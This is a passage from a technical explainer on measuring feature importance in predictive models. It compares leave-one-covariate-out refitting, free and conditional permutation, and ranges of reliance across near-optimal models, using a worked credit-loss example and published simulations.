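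The result for permutation has a weakness, because shuffling produces combinations of feature values that never occur, such as pregnant men, and the conditional mean is undefined for them. The result holds if we extend the oracle to those combinations in a way that ignores the useless feature, but fitted models need not ignore it there. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out useless features, and their experiments with boosted trees, forests and neural networks support this. But in Hooker and Mentch's simulation with strongly correlated features, a forest's predictions varied with a useless feature precisely where there were no data.

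### Many good models, one conditional mean

Population importance depends on the distribution $P$ and the list of features, which determine the conditional mean except on a set of cases with probability zero. The Rashomon effect, where many different models predict about equally well, therefore doesn't imply that there is no true model for a feature to matter in.

Under squared error, the oracle is the conditional mean, and a model whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the oracle's has predictions whose mean squared distance from the oracle's is at most $\epsilon$. Models with near-optimal loss can still differ widely in how much they rely on a feature. In the example with $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise and a correlation of 0.9, three models within 5% of the lowest loss had reliances on $X_1$ of 0.55, 2.00 and 4.35. The population importance of $X_1$ is 0.19 whichever model is used.

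There may be too little data to single out the conditional mean. With 100 test cases, the best of those three models differs in loss from each of the others by about one standard error of the difference, so the analyst cannot tell which is closest to the oracle. The estimate of importance is then uncertain, but the quantity being estimated is still well defined. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore account for competing models when they estimate importance, not when they define it. They cite a finding that averaging several models' predictions and computing importance once is generally better than averaging the models' separate importance scores.

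Population importance depends on the list of features. If the researcher adds a branch code that duplicates postcode, postcode's importance drops to zero, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. It also depends on the population, so a figure for last year's borrowers may not hold for this year's.

### No test without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018) identify a more serious difficulty in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose income is continuous, and a test of whether postcode and default are independent given income wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Shah and Peters prove that the test then also rejects independence at most 5% of the time when postcode does matter, however strongly. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are known to be bounded.

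A thought experiment with two populations shows why. In the first, postcode affects default among people with the same income. In the second, the distant decimals of each person's income encode their postcode, so income determines postcode, and postcode adds nothing once income is known. The code can sit arbitrarily far out in the decimals, so any given test can fail to tell samples from the two populations apart. A test that rejects only rarely in every population with such a code must therefore reject only rarely in the first population too.

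The result requires the conditioning variable, income, to be continuous. If income came in a few broad bands, the researcher could test for independence within each band by shuffling the postcodes in that band. The result holds whether or not postcode and default are continuous.

For a yes-or-no outcome, zero population importance is the same as conditional independence, so the theorem applies to every test of zero importance, including the one based on sample splitting. That test avoids the theorem's conclusion only because of its assumptions. Its rate condition excludes populations where the relationship is hidden in distant decimal places, because no learner could find such a relationship at the required rate. The data cannot fully verify this condition, so the researcher has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject.

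Shah and Peters respond with a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. They call the test statistic the *generalised covariance measure*. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors of estimation shrinks faster than $1/n$, which holds if the square root of each shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the same rate as before.

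The test misses effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise. Increasing $W$ raises the outcome when $Z$ is positive and lowers it when $Z$ is negative, so the errors are uncorrelated even though $W$ has an importance of 1.

Under squared error, a feature's importance in the population cannot exceed the expected loss of the best predictor that doesn't use it. It therefore cannot exceed the expected loss of any fitted model that doesn't use the feature, whatever learner produced that model. If a model without postcode predicts almost perfectly on new cases, postcode has very little importance in the population.

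### How well current learners recover it

With real data, nobody knows the true importance, so researchers compare learners on simulated populations. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen published such a study of *tabular foundation models*, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. These models take the labelled cases of a new data set as input and predict from them without further training. The study compared two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with an elastic net and with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three programs that grow decision trees in sequence, each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

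The populations had 10 or 50 normally distributed features, and the learners trained on 200 or 1,000 cases. Some features drove the outcome. Others were partners that shared a driver's role in the formula or proxies that only correlated with a driver, and 60% of the features were noise. The correlation within pairs was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome was a linear, threshold, nonlinear or pure interaction function of the drivers. Combining these settings gave 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times.

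Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated four kinds of population importance exactly and paired them with suitable estimators. They estimated a feature's importance on its own by fitting a model with only that feature. They used LOCO to estimate the loss from dropping a feature and conditional SAGE to estimate the Shapley average. For structural importance, which only records whether the oracle needs a feature, they tried all three estimators.

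| Result, averaged over scenarios | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | The three tree programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance alone, nonlinear: share of important features found | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 |
| Importance alone, nonlinear: error in relative size | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053 to 0.098 |
| Loss when dropped, interactions: error in relative size | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044 to 0.058 |
| Shapley average, nonlinear: rank correlation with the truth | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 |

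The foundation models did best on importance alone. On the loss from dropping a feature, they were more accurate than the tree programs at ranking features and estimating the relative sizes of the losses, but not clearly better at finding the important features. They did worse with interactions, 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, finding 67% and 57% of the important features against an average of 75% for the tree programs. The two groups performed about equally well on structural importance and Shapley averages.

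Of all the learners, the elastic net predicted linear outcomes best, but with LOCO it found only 52% of the structurally important features for nonlinear outcomes and 37% for interactions. In theory, this would be expected of a learner that cannot approach the oracle.

Part of the foundation models' advantage on importance alone probably comes from how the tree programs were tuned. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned them once, on all the features, and reused the settings for models with a single feature, which can make those models overfit badly. There are signs of this in the interaction outcomes, where every feature has zero importance alone. The absolute scores from the tree programs still summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the comparison.

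Even the better learners were far from perfect. For interactions, the foundation models' LOCO rankings of the features other than pure noise had an average correlation of only 0.73 to 0.75 with the true ranking. Some of the conditions were also favourable, since the scoring assumed that the analyst knew how many features were important, and SAGE used the true distribution of the features, which a bank would have to estimate.

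## Can the three measures disagree on the same data?

They can, even when nobody has made an estimation error. Take three standard normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is independent of both. The outcome is

$$Y = X_1 + 0.5(X_3^2 - 1) + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the features and has mean 0 and variance 1. For the bank, $Y$ could be the loss on a loan, $X_1$ the borrower's debt, $X_2$ a second, less accurate record of the same debt, and $X_3$ age, if the youngest and oldest borrowers cost the bank more than those in between. $X_2$ does not appear in the formula, but it is a good stand-in for $X_1$.

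Every score below is a difference in expected squared error, so 0 means removing the feature does not change accuracy. The model class is all linear models with an intercept. The distribution is known, so the scores are exact and sampling error does not cause the disagreements.

The variance of $Y$ has three parts. $X_1$ contributes 1, $0.5X_3^2$ contributes 0.5 because $X_3^2$ has variance 2, and the noise contributes 1. Predicting the average outcome for everyone therefore has a loss of 2.5. The oracle, $f_0(x) = x_1 + 0.5(x_3^2 - 1)$, has a loss of 1.

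### Leaving a feature out

Without $X_1$, the best predictor replaces it with $0.9X_2$, its average value given $X_2$. The mean squared error of this replacement is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the loss rises from 1 to 1.19. Leaving out $X_2$ does not change the loss because the oracle does not use it. Leaving out $X_3$ removes the curved term and raises the loss to 1.5. The population importances are 0.19, 0 and 0.5.

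In the linear class, the best model is $f(x) = x_1$, with a loss of 1.5. It gives $X_3$ no weight because $\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_3) = 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[X_3^3] = 0$. The outcome is high at both ends of $X_3$ and low in the middle, and the best straight line through such a curve is flat. Refitting without $X_1$ gives $0.9x_2$, with a loss of 1.69. Refitting without $X_2$ or without $X_3$ gives $x_1$ again. The drop-and-refit scores are therefore 0.19 for $X_1$ and 0 for both $X_2$ and $X_3$.

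The linear class thus gets two of the three population values right, although its best model is far from the oracle. An identity in Zhao and Williamson explains why. Let $f$ and $f_{-j}$ be the models with and without feature $j$, and $f_0$ and $f_{0,-j}$ the corresponding oracles. Under squared error, the refitting score minus the population importance equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{-j} - f_{0,-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_0)^2\big]$$

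The full linear model lacks the curved term, so its mean squared distance from the oracle is 0.5. When $X_1$ or $X_2$ is removed, the reduced linear model lacks the same term, so the difference between the two errors is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Removing $X_3$ also removes the curved term from the oracle, so the reduced linear model matches the reduced oracle exactly. The difference is then $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which cancels all of the importance of $X_3$.

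Real learners can also fail this way. In 262 of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's 600 runs with pure interactions, every LOCO score from the elastic net was zero.

### Shuffling a feature in three linear models

A linear model's reliance on feature $j$, measured as a difference, is twice its coefficient $\beta_j$ times the covariance of $X_j$ with the part of $Y$ that the model's other terms leave unexplained. The covariances of $Y$ with the three features are 1, 0.9 and 0.

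The best linear model, $x_1$, has a reliance of $2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$ on $X_1$ and none on the other variables. The model $0.9x_2$ relies only on $X_2$, with a reliance of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62$. A bank without the first debt record would arrive at this second model.

The predictions of the third model, $2x_1 - x_2$, differ from those of $x_1$ by $X_1 - X_2$, which has a variance of only $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so the model's loss is 1.70. Its reliance is $2 \times 2 \times (1 + 0.9) = 7.6$ on $X_1$ and $2 \times (-1) \times (0.9 - 1.8) = 1.8$ on $X_2$.

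Shuffling $X_1$ raises this model's loss to 9.3, far above the 2.5 of a constant prediction, mainly because the shuffling combines values that rarely occur together in real records.

Any of the three models could plausibly result from an analysis, because a small test sample cannot reliably distinguish them. Liu and Lodi found a similar substitution when they searched for good sparse logistic models on synthetic data with 1,000 features and a correlation parameter of 0.9. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, one of the true signals, and the two received similar importance scores.

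No linear model relies on $X_3$, even one that uses it. The model $x_1 + 0.4x_3$ has a loss of 1.66, and shuffling $X_3$ changes its predictions for nearly every borrower. But its loss stays the same, because the real values of $X_3$ are no more useful to this model than random ones.

### The range across good linear models

With a tolerance of 0.2, the Rashomon set contains every linear model with a loss of at most 1.7. Write the coefficients as $1 + d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, so that the $d$'s measure the distance from the best model. With the best intercept, a model is in the set if

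$$d_1^2 + 1.8\,d_1 d_2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 \le 0.2$$

and its reliances on the three features are $2(1 + d_1)(1 - 0.9d_2)$, $-1.8\,d_1 d_2$ and 0.

Raising one debt coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount $a$ moves away from the best model with the smallest increase in loss, only $0.2a^2$. The tolerance allows $a$ to go from −1 to 1. At one end of this range is the model $2x_1 - x_2$, with reliances of 7.6 on $X_1$ and 1.8 on $X_2$, and at the other is $x_2$ alone, with reliances of 0 and 1.8. The exact maximum for $X_1$ exceeds 7.6 by about 0.0001, and the maximum for $X_2$ is exactly 1.8.

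The exact minima are slightly negative, about −0.009 for $X_1$ and −0.095 for $X_2$. For example, the model $1.23x_1 + 0.23x_2$ gives $X_1$ too much weight and adds more of the same information through $X_2$, so it predicts slightly better when $X_2$ is scrambled. A negative minimum has little practical meaning if some good model does not rely on the feature at all. Here, the good model $0.9x_2$ leaves out $X_1$, and the good model $x_1$ leaves out $X_2$. Fisher and colleagues therefore cut such ranges off at the value for no reliance when they analyzed COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. With the same cut, model class reliance runs from 0 to about 7.6 for $X_1$ and from 0 to 1.8 for $X_2$, and is exactly 0 for $X_3$.

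Such a range need not contain the oracle's own reliance. The oracle's reliances are 2, 0 and 1, and the ranges contain the first two but not the third. Fisher and colleagues state that, for the range to contain the oracle's reliance, the class must include a good model that relies on the feature exactly as much as the oracle does. No linear model does this for $X_3$, so a larger tolerance would not help.

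They also tested how curved the outcome can be before intervals based on linear models become unreliable. The outcome was $X_1 + 2X_2 - \gamma(X_1^2 + X_2^2)$ plus noise, and they built the intervals from the ranges of reliance among good linear models. The intervals contained the oracle's reliance as often as intended up to $\gamma = 0.3$, but not at 0.4 or 0.5. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Each feature in this test still had a linear trend with the outcome, whereas $X_3$ has none.

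Adding the single term $x_3^2$ to the class changes the result, even though the data are the same. The best model is then the oracle, and refitting gives the correct value of 0.5 for $X_3$. Reliance on $X_3$ at the same tolerance ranges from 0.37 to 1.63, so every good model now relies on $X_3$, whereas none did before.

### The same predictor with different removal methods

Keeping the predictor fixed at the oracle isolates the effect of the removal method. Shuffling $X_1$ freely replaces each value with an independent one, and the mean squared difference between two independent standard normal values is 2. For $X_3$, the mean squared change in the curved term is $0.25 \times (2 + 2) = 1$. The scores for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are therefore 2, 0 and 1, which makes $X_1$ look twice as important as $X_3$, although $X_3$ was more than twice as important as $X_1$ when the features were left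 out.

Shuffling $X_1$ only among cases with the same $X_2$ and $X_3$ gives it a score of $2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$. The score for $X_3$ stays at 1 because $X_3$ is independent of the other features. Both scores are twice the corresponding leave-out values, so the order again matches the leave-out order.

The factor of two arises because a shuffle replaces the feature with a random draw, while leaving it out replaces it with a best guess. The guess $0.9X_2$ has an error variance of 0.19 for $X_1$, and a random draw adds another 0.19. Under a formula from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, if the analyst averages the oracle's predictions over $k$ such draws before computing the loss, the loss rises by $0.19(1 + 1/k)$. The rise is 0.38 for one draw and 0.209 for ten, and as $k$ grows it approaches 0.19, the rise from leaving the feature out.

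(Their list of equivalent expressions for this quantity begins with the average variance of $Y$ given the other features. That expression also includes the noise, so it would give 1.19, 1 and 1.5 here. The variance should be that of the oracle's prediction.)

The factor of two affects $X_1$ and $X_3$ equally, so it cannot reverse their order. The order reverses because free shuffling does not account for the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If that correlation is $\rho$, the leave-out value of $X_1$ is $1 - \rho^2$, while its free-shuffling score is always 2. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.71, the leave-out value of $X_1$ falls below $X_3$'s value of 0.5, and the two methods rank the variables differently.

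*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports the same pattern in simulations with fitted models. Its alternatives to free shuffling included conditional shuffling, refitting without the feature, and refitting on data in which the feature was shuffled. All of them ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and gave the two correlated features lower scores as the correlation grew. Free shuffling with a fixed model did not lower those scores as the correlation grew. In the worked example, refitting on shuffled data would give $X_1$ a score of 0.19, because the shuffled column would have no predictive value and the refitted model would use $X_2$ instead.

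Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite Molnar's view that conditional shuffling and refitting are not comparable, because shuffling is used to interpret one model and refitting to interpret a learner. They reply that both methods aim at the same population quantity. The example supports them when the predictor is the oracle. Molnar's warning still holds for a good model that is not the oracle, because the conditional score of $X_1$ for any linear model is $0.38\beta_1$, which depends on the model's coefficient. Half of that score is 0.19 for $x_1$, 0.38 for $2x_1 - x_2$ and 0 for $0.9x_2$.

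The low value of 0.19 is a case of correlation distortion. Du and colleagues, who simulated a similar outcome, count such a value as an underestimate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that whether it is one depends on the purpose. In their example, a house's floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should discount the overlap, but someone looking for useful predictors may not want to.

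### Where each disagreement comes from

| Whose importance | How the feature is removed | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | left out | 0.19 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear class | left out, model refitted | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear models with loss up to 1.7 | shuffled freely | 0 to 7.6 | 0 to 1.8 | 0 |
| Model $x_1$, loss 1.5 | shuffled freely | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model $0.9x_2$, loss 1.69 | shuffled freely | 0 | 1.62 | 0 |
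| Model $2x_1 - x_2$, loss 1.70 | shuffled freely | 7.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Oracle, loss 1 | shuffled freely | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle, loss 1 | shuffled given the other features | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |

When two rows match in one of the first two columns, the other column explains their disagreement. The population and linear-class scores both come from leaving the feature out, so they differ on $X_3$ because one measures importance in the population and the other in the linear class. The scores for the three linear models all come from free shuffling, so they differ because each measures importance in a different model. The two oracle rows differ only in the removal method. The population row can be grouped with them because the distribution determines the oracle, so the removal method alone changes the score for $X_1$ from 0.19 to 2.

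Other pairs of rows differ in both columns, and an analyst can separate the causes by changing one column at a time. People compare the population row with the row for $x_1$ when they treat a permutation score as a fact about the world. Changing only the removal method gives the freely shuffled oracle, and the score rises from 0.19 to 2 for $X_1$ and from 0.5 to 1 for $X_3$. Replacing the oracle with the linear model then leaves the score of $X_1$ at 2, so the disagreement about $X_1$ comes entirely from the removal method. The same replacement lowers the score of $X_3$ to 0.

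The two rows for the linear class also differ in both respects. With a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set contains only the model $x_1$, and the range for $X_1$ shrinks to the single value 2. Shuffling instead of refitting raises the value from 0.19 to 2, and admitting more models widens it to a range of 0 to 7.6.

The two causes can also interact. Under free shuffling, the linear models give $X_2$ scores of 0, 1.62 and 1.8. Under conditional shuffling, all three scores are 0, even for the model that uses only $X_2$. Among borrowers with the same true debt and age, the second record is unrelated to the loss, so exchanging it between them does not make the predictions worse. The scores for $X_2$ therefore differ only when the models differ and the removal method counts shared information.

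### What a single row would lead a reader to believe

$X_1$ has a low score in the population row because there is a second record of debt. Losing both records would raise the loss by 1, twice as much as losing age would. A reader shown only the population row would wrongly think that debt matters less than age.

A reader could wrongly conclude from the refitting row for the linear class that age has nothing to do with losses. The row with the ranges would make this mistake more convincing, because the exact 0 for $X_3$ looks like the most certain result in the table. The reader could take it to mean that no good model of any kind needs age, but it applies only to linear models.

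From the row for $x_1$, a reader would conclude that the second debt record carries no information, although on its own it lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.69. From the row for $0.9x_2$, the reader would instead conclude that the second record drives losses and the true debt is irrelevant. The row for $2x_1 - x_2$ would suggest that an accurate model needs both records and that the first has an importance of 7.6, about three times the variance of the outcome.

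A manager who relied on the freely shuffled oracle would conclude that losing the first debt record increases prediction error twice as much as losing age, when the actual increases are 0.19 for the debt record and 0.5 for age. A manager who relied on the last row would get the order right but would think each increase was twice its actual size.

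## When can one kind of importance stand in for another?

An analyst can compute a refitting or shuffling score from fitted models and test data, but population importance depends on an oracle that nobody has. In the worked example, reporting such a score as population importance would have been right for the debt records but wrong for age.

### Refitting and the population value

Zhao and Williamson work out how far a refitting score is from the population value. Under squared error, the loss of a full model $f$ exceeds that of the oracle $f_0$ by the mean squared distance between the two. The same holds for the model $f_{-j}$, refitted without feature $j$, and its own oracle $f_{0,-j}$. Subtracting one excess loss from the other gives the identity that explained the refitting scores in the worked example:

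$$\big\{R(f_{-j}) - R(f)\big\} - \psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{-j} - f_{0,-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_0)^2\big]$$

The first term on the left is the refitting score and $\psi_j$ is the population importance, so the right-hand side equals, up to sign, what Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call model error. A poor full model lowers the score, and a poor reduced model raises it. Two poor models still give the correct population importance if they are equally far from their oracles, as happened with the debt records.

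An interval around the score is also valid for the population importance only if the gap between the two is small compared with the sampling error. Zhao and Williamson therefore require both models to approach their oracles faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the same rate that direct estimation of population importance needs. They also assume that each method's interval is valid for its own target and that the case-by-case differences in loss approach those of the oracles. The assumption about losses follows from the rate condition if outcomes and predictions are bounded. Under these conditions, the two estimates have the same distribution in large samples, and the analyst can use either interval for the population importance.

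The theorem does not cover features with zero importance, because it requires the difference in loss between the two oracles to vary from case to case. A researcher who wants to know whether postcode matters at all therefore cannot use the theorem to justify replacing one interval with the other.

Losses other than squared error have no such identity in general. For these losses, Zhao and Williamson directly assume that the excess losses of the two models differ by less than the sampling error.

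### Scores without refitting

The refitting method in their comparison is *minipatch LOCO*, which Gan, Zheng and Allen proposed in 2022. A minipatch is a random subset of both the cases and the features. The analyst fits the same learner to several hundred minipatches. For each case, the full prediction averages the predictions of all fits not trained on that case, and the reduced prediction averages only those from fits that also lacked feature $j$. The score is the average difference in loss between the two predictions, and its interval comes from the spread of the differences across cases.

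Once the ensemble exists, computing the scores requires no refitting or held-out data, so it adds almost no work. According to *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), the method also does especially well with correlated features, because averaging over minipatches acts as a form of regularisation.

However, the averages can be based on few fits. With 500 minipatches that each take 80% of the cases and 80% of the features, about 100 fits leave out a given case, and only about 20 of those also leave out a given feature.

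Another drawback, which is relevant to the theorem, is that a fifth of the fits behind the "full" prediction were trained without feature $j$, so that prediction is partly a reduced one. If feature $j$ matters, the ensemble does not converge to the oracle as the data grow unless the share of features in each minipatch also approaches 100%. Minipatch LOCO can therefore come close to the population importance without converging to it.

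Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, reduce this problem by choosing features for new minipatches according to their importance so far. Important features then enter more of the fits, and the ensemble predicts substantially better. Although the same data now determine both the sampling and the scores, Cheng and Zheng prove that the intervals remain valid in large samples. The intervals still describe the importance of features to that ensemble.

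### A simulation with a known answer

Zhao and Williamson simulated 200 data sets of 1,000 cases with 60 independent standard normal features. The outcome was yes or no, and the probability of yes followed a logistic curve in $2X_1 - 2X_2$. The other 58 features were noise. (The paper prints an exponential, which can exceed 1, but the reported population value fits the logistic form.) $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a population importance of 0.0710.

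They compared minipatch LOCO with the sample-splitting estimator of population importance, using several learners with both. For each learner, they also computed a reference value, the importance of $X_1$ for that learner. The intervals were meant to have 95% coverage.

| Method and learner | Average estimate | Learner's reference value | Intervals that contain 0.0710 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minipatch LOCO, logistic regression | 0.0692 | 0.0708 | 92.0% |
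| Minipatch LOCO, linear model | 0.0588 | 0.0571 | 58.5% |
| Minipatch LOCO, strong forest | 0.0540 | 0.0690 | 8.0% |
| Minipatch LOCO, middle forest | 0.0496 | 0.0672 | 0.5% |
| Minipatch LOCO, weak forest | 0.0363 | 0.0612 | 0% |
| Population estimator, logistic regression | 0.0720 | 0.0708 | 88.0% |
| Population estimator, linear model | 0.0619 | 0.0571 | 90.0% |
| Population estimator, forest | 0.0592 | 0.0690 | 57.5% |

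Logistic regression is the right kind of model here, so the learner's value almost equals the population value, and it matters little which one an analyst wants. The minipatch estimate is 2.5% too low on average, as expected if a fifth of the fits lack $X_1$.

The identity explains the linear model's shortfall of 0.0139. In large samples, the full linear model's squared distance from its oracle is about 0.0164, while the reduced model's is only about 0.0025. When both features are known, the true probability follows a steep S-curve that a straight line fits badly. Without $X_1$ the curve is flatter, so a line fits it better and the two errors don't cancel.

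The population estimator has nearly the same bias with a linear model, yet 90% of its intervals contain the population value because they are wide. Its average standard error is 0.024, three times that of minipatch LOCO, mostly because of the sample splitting. In a much larger sample the intervals would be narrower, and far fewer of them would contain the population value. So choosing an estimator designed for population importance is not enough to get it.

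The forests did worst. The weak forest had to keep about 300 of a minipatch's 800 cases in every leaf, so it could hardly fit the curve. But even the strong forest's estimates were well below its own reference value, which its intervals contained only 11% of the time. The intervals may still be valid for their own target, because each is for the particular ensemble fitted in that run, while the reference is one fixed number per learner. But an analyst with 1,000 cases and a random forest, a common situation, could have been wrong about the population more than nine times in ten.

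Averaging the predictions of several models is one way to get closer to the oracle. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues for doing this before computing importance, instead of averaging the importance scores of separate models. The squared distance of an averaged prediction from the oracle is never larger than the average squared distance of the single models, so both terms on the right of the identity shrink. Averaging the scores leaves both terms at their average over the single models. Neither approach removes an error that all the models share, such as a curve that none of them fits.

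### Groups of features, and an HIV data set

A second simulation had 2,000 cases and 800 features in 14 groups. Groups 1, 2 and 3 overlapped and held all 120 features that affected the outcome. Minipatch LOCO and the population estimator both used a lasso-penalised logistic regression, and in all 500 runs their intervals for these three groups were entirely above zero. But Minipatch LOCO gave each group an importance of 0.080, while the population estimator gave values between 0.052 and 0.054.

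Zhao and Williamson note that minipatch LOCO cannot tell the three groups apart, because a minipatch that lacks one of them must lack all three. This also affects the theorem, though they do not say so. The oracle without group 1 would still use the predictive features that groups 2 and 3 share with each other, but the reduced minipatch ensemble never has access to those features, so it cannot approach that oracle with any amount of data. When groups overlap in this way, minipatch LOCO cannot stand in for the population importance of group 1, because it measures the loss of all the signal and the population importance measures the loss of only part of it.

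The useless groups have a population importance of exactly zero, but their minipatch scores ranged from −0.0050 to −0.0024 and were consistently negative across runs. The sampling scheme probably explains this too. Each minipatch draws five of the 14 groups, and 77% of minipatches include at least one of the three useful groups. Among minipatches that lack a given useless group, the share rises to at least 80%, so leaving out a useless group gives a slightly better ensemble.

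The real data concern VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many strains of HIV. The task was to use about 800 features of the virus's outer protein, again in 14 overlapping groups, to predict which of 611 viruses are sensitive to VRC01. Both methods ranked the same three groups among the highest: the sites where VRC01 binds, the sites where the virus binds to the CD4 receptor on human cells, and the sites with enough exposed surface. Biologists had expected the first two. Minipatch LOCO also gave a high score to a group of sites where attached sugars may affect VRC01. Zhao and Williamson suggest that this group shares information with other groups. Shared features could also explain the high score, because removing this group from the minipatches also removes every group that has a feature in common with it.

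The methods agreed less about single features within the binding sites. Their top-20 lists partly overlapped, for instance at positions 463, 465 and 466 of the protein. Minipatch LOCO gave many features small positive scores with narrow intervals, while the population estimator's intervals were wider and often included zero. This is expected when many correlated features share the signal, because the true values are then small compared with the errors of the fitted models.

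The two methods' agreement on the top groups is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that either one recovered the population importance. Both used the same penalised regression, so both miss whatever it misses. The data have more features than viruses, so we cannot expect the regression to be close to the oracle.

### When a range of reliance contains the oracle's

For the range of reliance among good models to contain the oracle's reliance under free shuffling, Fisher and colleagues require only that one good model rely on the feature exactly as much as the oracle does. That model may differ from the oracle in every other respect. In the worked example, the linear class failed this condition for age but met it for both debt records, even though none of its models included the curved effect of age.

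In their simulation with an increasingly curved outcome, intervals from the range of linear models were modestly more robust than standard intervals based on a single model, but two to four times as wide. As the previous section described, the intervals from the range kept their coverage up to a curvature of 0.3 and failed from 0.4. The standard intervals, which came from the spread of reliance across linear models fitted to 500 bootstrap samples, one per sample, began to fail at 0.3. Most of the failures at higher curvature occurred because the class of linear models no longer contained a good model with the right reliance.

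They then apply the same assumption with COMPAS as the unknown function. COMPAS is a commercial score for predicting reoffending, and its formula is secret. They fitted flexible kernel models to predict its violence score for defendants in Broward County, Florida, from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. Among good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and the bootstrap interval extended to 1.73. If some good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies, the interval makes it unlikely that scrambling this information would raise COMPAS's error by more than 73%.

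Nobody outside the company can check that assumption, and there is reason to doubt it for the other three features. The upper limit of reliance on them was 3.61, which was also the highest value for any model in the class, including models that predict badly. The cap on the models' complexity set this limit. If COMPAS relies on age and criminal record more heavily than the cap allows, no model in the class can match that reliance.

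### Permutation scores and the oracle

Most published importance scores come from shuffling a feature in one fitted model, without any search for other good models. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, treat such a score as an estimate of the permutation importance of the oracle. The expected squared error of the estimate then splits in the usual way:

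$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{PFI}_{\hat f} - \mathrm{PFI}_{f_0})^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Here $\mathrm{PFI}_f$ is the rise in model $f$'s loss when the feature is shuffled, and the average is over the models that the learner would return for different training sets. The bias is the error that remains after averaging over those models. The variance reflects how much the score depends on the training set. Shuffling a finite test sample adds a third error, the only one that a conventional interval for a fixed model covers.

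Conditional shuffling has a convenient property under squared error. It leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged, so the model's predictions vary just as much after the shuffle as before. All that changes is how closely they follow the oracle's. Molnar and colleagues prove that the oracle's conditional score exceeds the model's by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_0 \mid X_{-j}) - \mathrm{Cov}(f_0, \hat f \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

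The covariance is linear in $\hat f$, so if a learner's errors average out over training sets, its conditional scores match the oracle's on average. Since the oracle's conditional score is twice the population importance, half the average score would then be an unbiased estimate of population importance.

Models usually miss some of what the oracle captures, so their scores tend to be too low. A score can be too high only if the model's predictions vary more with the feature than the oracle's do. The model $2x_1 - x_2$ in the worked example is such a case. Its conditional score for $X_1$ is 0.76, while the oracle's is 0.38.

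This result does not hold for free shuffling. The score then includes the average squared prediction on the shuffled records, where the model's variance does not cancel. Even if a learner is right on average everywhere, including on impossible records, its average score exceeds the oracle's by the variance of its predictions on shuffled records minus their variance on real ones. Predictions from models trained on different training sets vary most where there are no data, so this difference is likely to be positive and large for strongly correlated features. This is another explanation for the inflated scores that Hooker and Mentch found in flexible models.

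Molnar and colleagues reduce the variance by refitting the model on about 15 resamples of the data and averaging the scores. Their confidence intervals use Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training sets. They checked these intervals in 10,000 repetitions of several simulations with linear models, trees and forests. Without the correction, nominal 95% intervals for permutation importance had coverage of only 21% to 68%. With it, coverage rose to between 59% and 99%, and linear models did worst. Drawing fresh data for every refit gave coverage of 94% or 95%, but an analyst with one data set cannot do this.

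All these figures are for coverage of the learner's average score, not the oracle's score, because resampling reveals variance but not bias. If a bank refits a linear model 15 times, every refit will miss a curved effect of age in the same way, and the narrow interval will look like good evidence that age is unimportant.

### When zeros agree

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know which features are useless, so the different kinds of importance need not agree in size. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort definitions of importance by what a value of zero means.

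| Kind of zero | A feature is useless if |
|---|---|
| Marginal | on its own, it is independent of the outcome |
| Conditional | given the other features, it is independent of the outcome |
| Risk-based | the best model in a chosen class predicts as well without it |
| Functional | a given prediction function ignores it |
| Causal | changing it would not change the outcome |

The conditional zero is a fact about the population, the risk-based zero also depends on a class of models, and the functional zero describes one function. (The causal zero is the subject of the next section.)

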